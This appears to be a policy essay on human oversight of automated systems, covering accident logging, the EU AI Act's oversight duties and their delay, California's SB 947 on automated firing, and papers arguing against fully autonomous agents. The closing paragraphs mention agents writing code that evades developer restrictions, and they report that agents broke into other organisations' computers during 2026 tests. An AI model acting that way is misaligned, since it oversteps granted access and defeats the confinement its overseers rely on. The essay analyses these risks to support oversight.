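
Any later oversight starts with logs. A useful log records what the sensors reported, which version of the software was running, which limits applied, and what the system did. It also has to survive the failure, which is why airliners carry their recorders in armoured cases. The EU's AI Act will require organisations that use high-risk systems to keep the automatic logs for at least six months. That is long enough for investigating a crash but too short for a slow error such as Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran for four years.

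Reports of near misses let people correct a system before it does serious harm. Since 1976, American pilots have been able to report mistakes confidentially to NASA, and the aviation regulator normally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the pilot reports it within ten days. A machine can record its near misses without such protection, but somebody has to define what counts as one. Each time a Simplex module switches to the simple controller, or a program reaches its rate limit, the complex system has left the conditions its designers planned for. Counting these events takes little effort, and a rising count is a reason to investigate even if nobody has been hurt.

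The investigator should be independent of both the operator and whoever approved the system, since either may be at fault. The US National Transportation Safety Board, which investigated the fatal Uber crash, issues no permits, so it is free to criticise regulators. However, it can only make recommendations, and someone else must act on them.

The hardest step is to withdraw permission while the evidence is incomplete. After the Lion Air crash in October 2018, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) let the 737 MAX keep flying while Boeing worked on new software. That December, the FAA estimated that without a fix the fleet could have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. The agency grounded the aircraft in March 2019, after a second crash and after most other countries had acted, and kept it grounded for 20 months. A prior agreement that permission lapses after a defined event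 would at least force the regulator to justify renewing it.

### Laws that keep a human link

Article 14 of the AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively in use. Under the current text, reproduced online in the European Commission's *Article 14*, overseers must be able to understand the system's abilities and limits, remain aware of automation bias, interpret the output correctly, and disregard or reverse it. They must also be able to stop the system so that it halts "in a safe state", which amounts to a requirement for a fallback.

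Article 14 does not generally require a person to approve each decision. Oversight must match the system's risks, autonomy and context, so a supervisor on the loop may be enough. But for remote biometric identification, such as picking out a face in a crowd, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. EU or national law can waive this requirement for policing, migration, border control and asylum.

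These duties do not apply yet because an amending regulation postponed them. The regulation entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new date as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems in fields such as employment, education, migration and access to essential services. For systems built into regulated products, the date is 2 August 2028. Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act when does it become enforceable now* (2026) explains that the delay gives a committee time to publish standards on how to comply.

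The standards will have to define effective oversight, which is the difficult part. Laux and Ruschemeier, in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, examine how unevenly the act divides responsibility for automation bias between the companies that provide a system and those that use it. The provider has to enable human overseers to be aware of the bias, but their employer sets the workload, and a warning on the screen won't help an officer who has 12 seconds per case. IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs* quotes a similar complaint that too many people treat human oversight as a panacea.

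In September 2026 California enacted a narrower rule, SB 947, which prohibits employers from relying solely on an automated system to discipline or fire an employee. The law applies from 1 July 2027, and GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026) reproduces its text. If the employer relies "primarily" on the system's output, a person must corroborate the decision. If that person cannot, or finds the output inaccurate, incomplete or misleading, the employer may not use the output. The employee must receive written notice and can ask for a description of the data about them that the system used.

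The corroboration requirement is weak because the reviewer can rely solely on the data that produced the output, though she may also use personnel files or interview witnesses. An earlier version required an "independent investigation", according to an analysis by the California Legislature, but the final text omits this. The National Law Review's *California Enacts Two New AI in Employment Bills* gives an example in which software flags an employee as chronically absent, and a reviewer finds from his file that he was on protected leave. Under the final text, she could meet the requirement by checking only the timecards the software used, which would show the same absences.

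The law also leaves "primarily relies" undefined, as the National Law Review's *California's 'No Robo Bosses Act'* notes, so an employer could claim that the software was only one factor among several. But once someone shows that the employer used the software, the employer must prove either that it did not rely primarily on the software or that it followed the rules. This is a sensible way to handle review that is only nominal, because the employer has the records.

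The civil penalty is $500 per violation. If a proper review takes two hours and costs $120, and the state catches one violation in ten, the expected penalty is $50, so an employer considering only cost would skip the review. Courts can also award punitive damages, which may change the calculation. The rule covers much less than a bill the governor vetoed in 2025. According to the National Law Review's *The Robots Are Here! California Enacts AI Restrictions For the Workplace*, that bill would also have applied to hiring, promotions and independent contractors.

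### The case against full autonomy

In *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) oppose building such systems, arguing that risks to people grow as users hand over more control. The paper describes five levels of AI agent. At the lowest, the model's output has no effect on what the program does next. At the fourth, the model chooses which functions to run, when and how, but people still determine which functions exist. At the fifth, which the paper defines as full autonomy, the model writes and runs new code.

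The boundary matters for security because, up to the fourth level, developers control the code that an agent can use. They can, for example, prevent it from communicating with outsiders. An agent that writes its own code may get around such a restriction in a way they didn't foresee. The paper recommends keeping agents semi-autonomous, with reliable ways to override them and clear limits on what they can do.

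Mitchell and colleagues base this on a review of research, product descriptions and news reports, from which they judged how each level affects values such as safety, privacy and efficiency. They did not measure accidents. They find "no clear benefit" in full autonomy, though they acknowledge in their summary that more autonomous agents may be more helpful and efficient. They respond to the argument that a fully autonomous general intelligence could help solve problems such as hunger and climate change by saying that people should keep some control over that too.

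Adewumi, Alkhaled and colleagues (2025), in *AI Must not be Fully Autonomous*, define full autonomy differently, as being able to develop one's own objectives and having no responsible human oversight. They reject any expiry date for their position because they think some of the arguments will always hold. They also say that a weapon without such oversight is an existential threat even if it only adapts to its surroundings. That claim is too strong, because automated weapons would generally lead to mass death only through human decisions or further failures.

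An insulin controller adjusts doses with no human link, but it is not fully autonomous by either definition because it cannot write new functions or choose a goal other than steady glucose. Most special-purpose systems have the same limits, so these papers give little reason to ban them. If anything, they support the operating envelope, which lets people control what a system can do without approving each action.

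Requiring a human to review every automated decision faces the objection that the review may be only nominal. Such a review makes matters worse if it persuades the organisation that it doesn't need tested limits, a stop control or a fallback. Well-tested limits are better than a human sign-off for a narrow task whose mistakes people can measure and contain. Human review is worthwhile for a decision to fire someone, provided the reviewer looks at other evidence, because such cases are few and the software's data often lacks relevant facts.

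The case against building agents that write their own code without limits still holds, because the objection shows only that adding a reviewer may not make them safe. An envelope is also much harder to set for these agents, because nobody can list in advance everything that new code might do. Programming tools already write and run code, and their developers try to confine it, but in 2026 some general-purpose agents broke into other organisations' computers during tests. Until developers can show that an agent cannot break out of its confinement, a ban on unconfined versions seems justified. Regulators would have to inspect the confinement itself, because a developer can call almost any restriction a predefined constraint.
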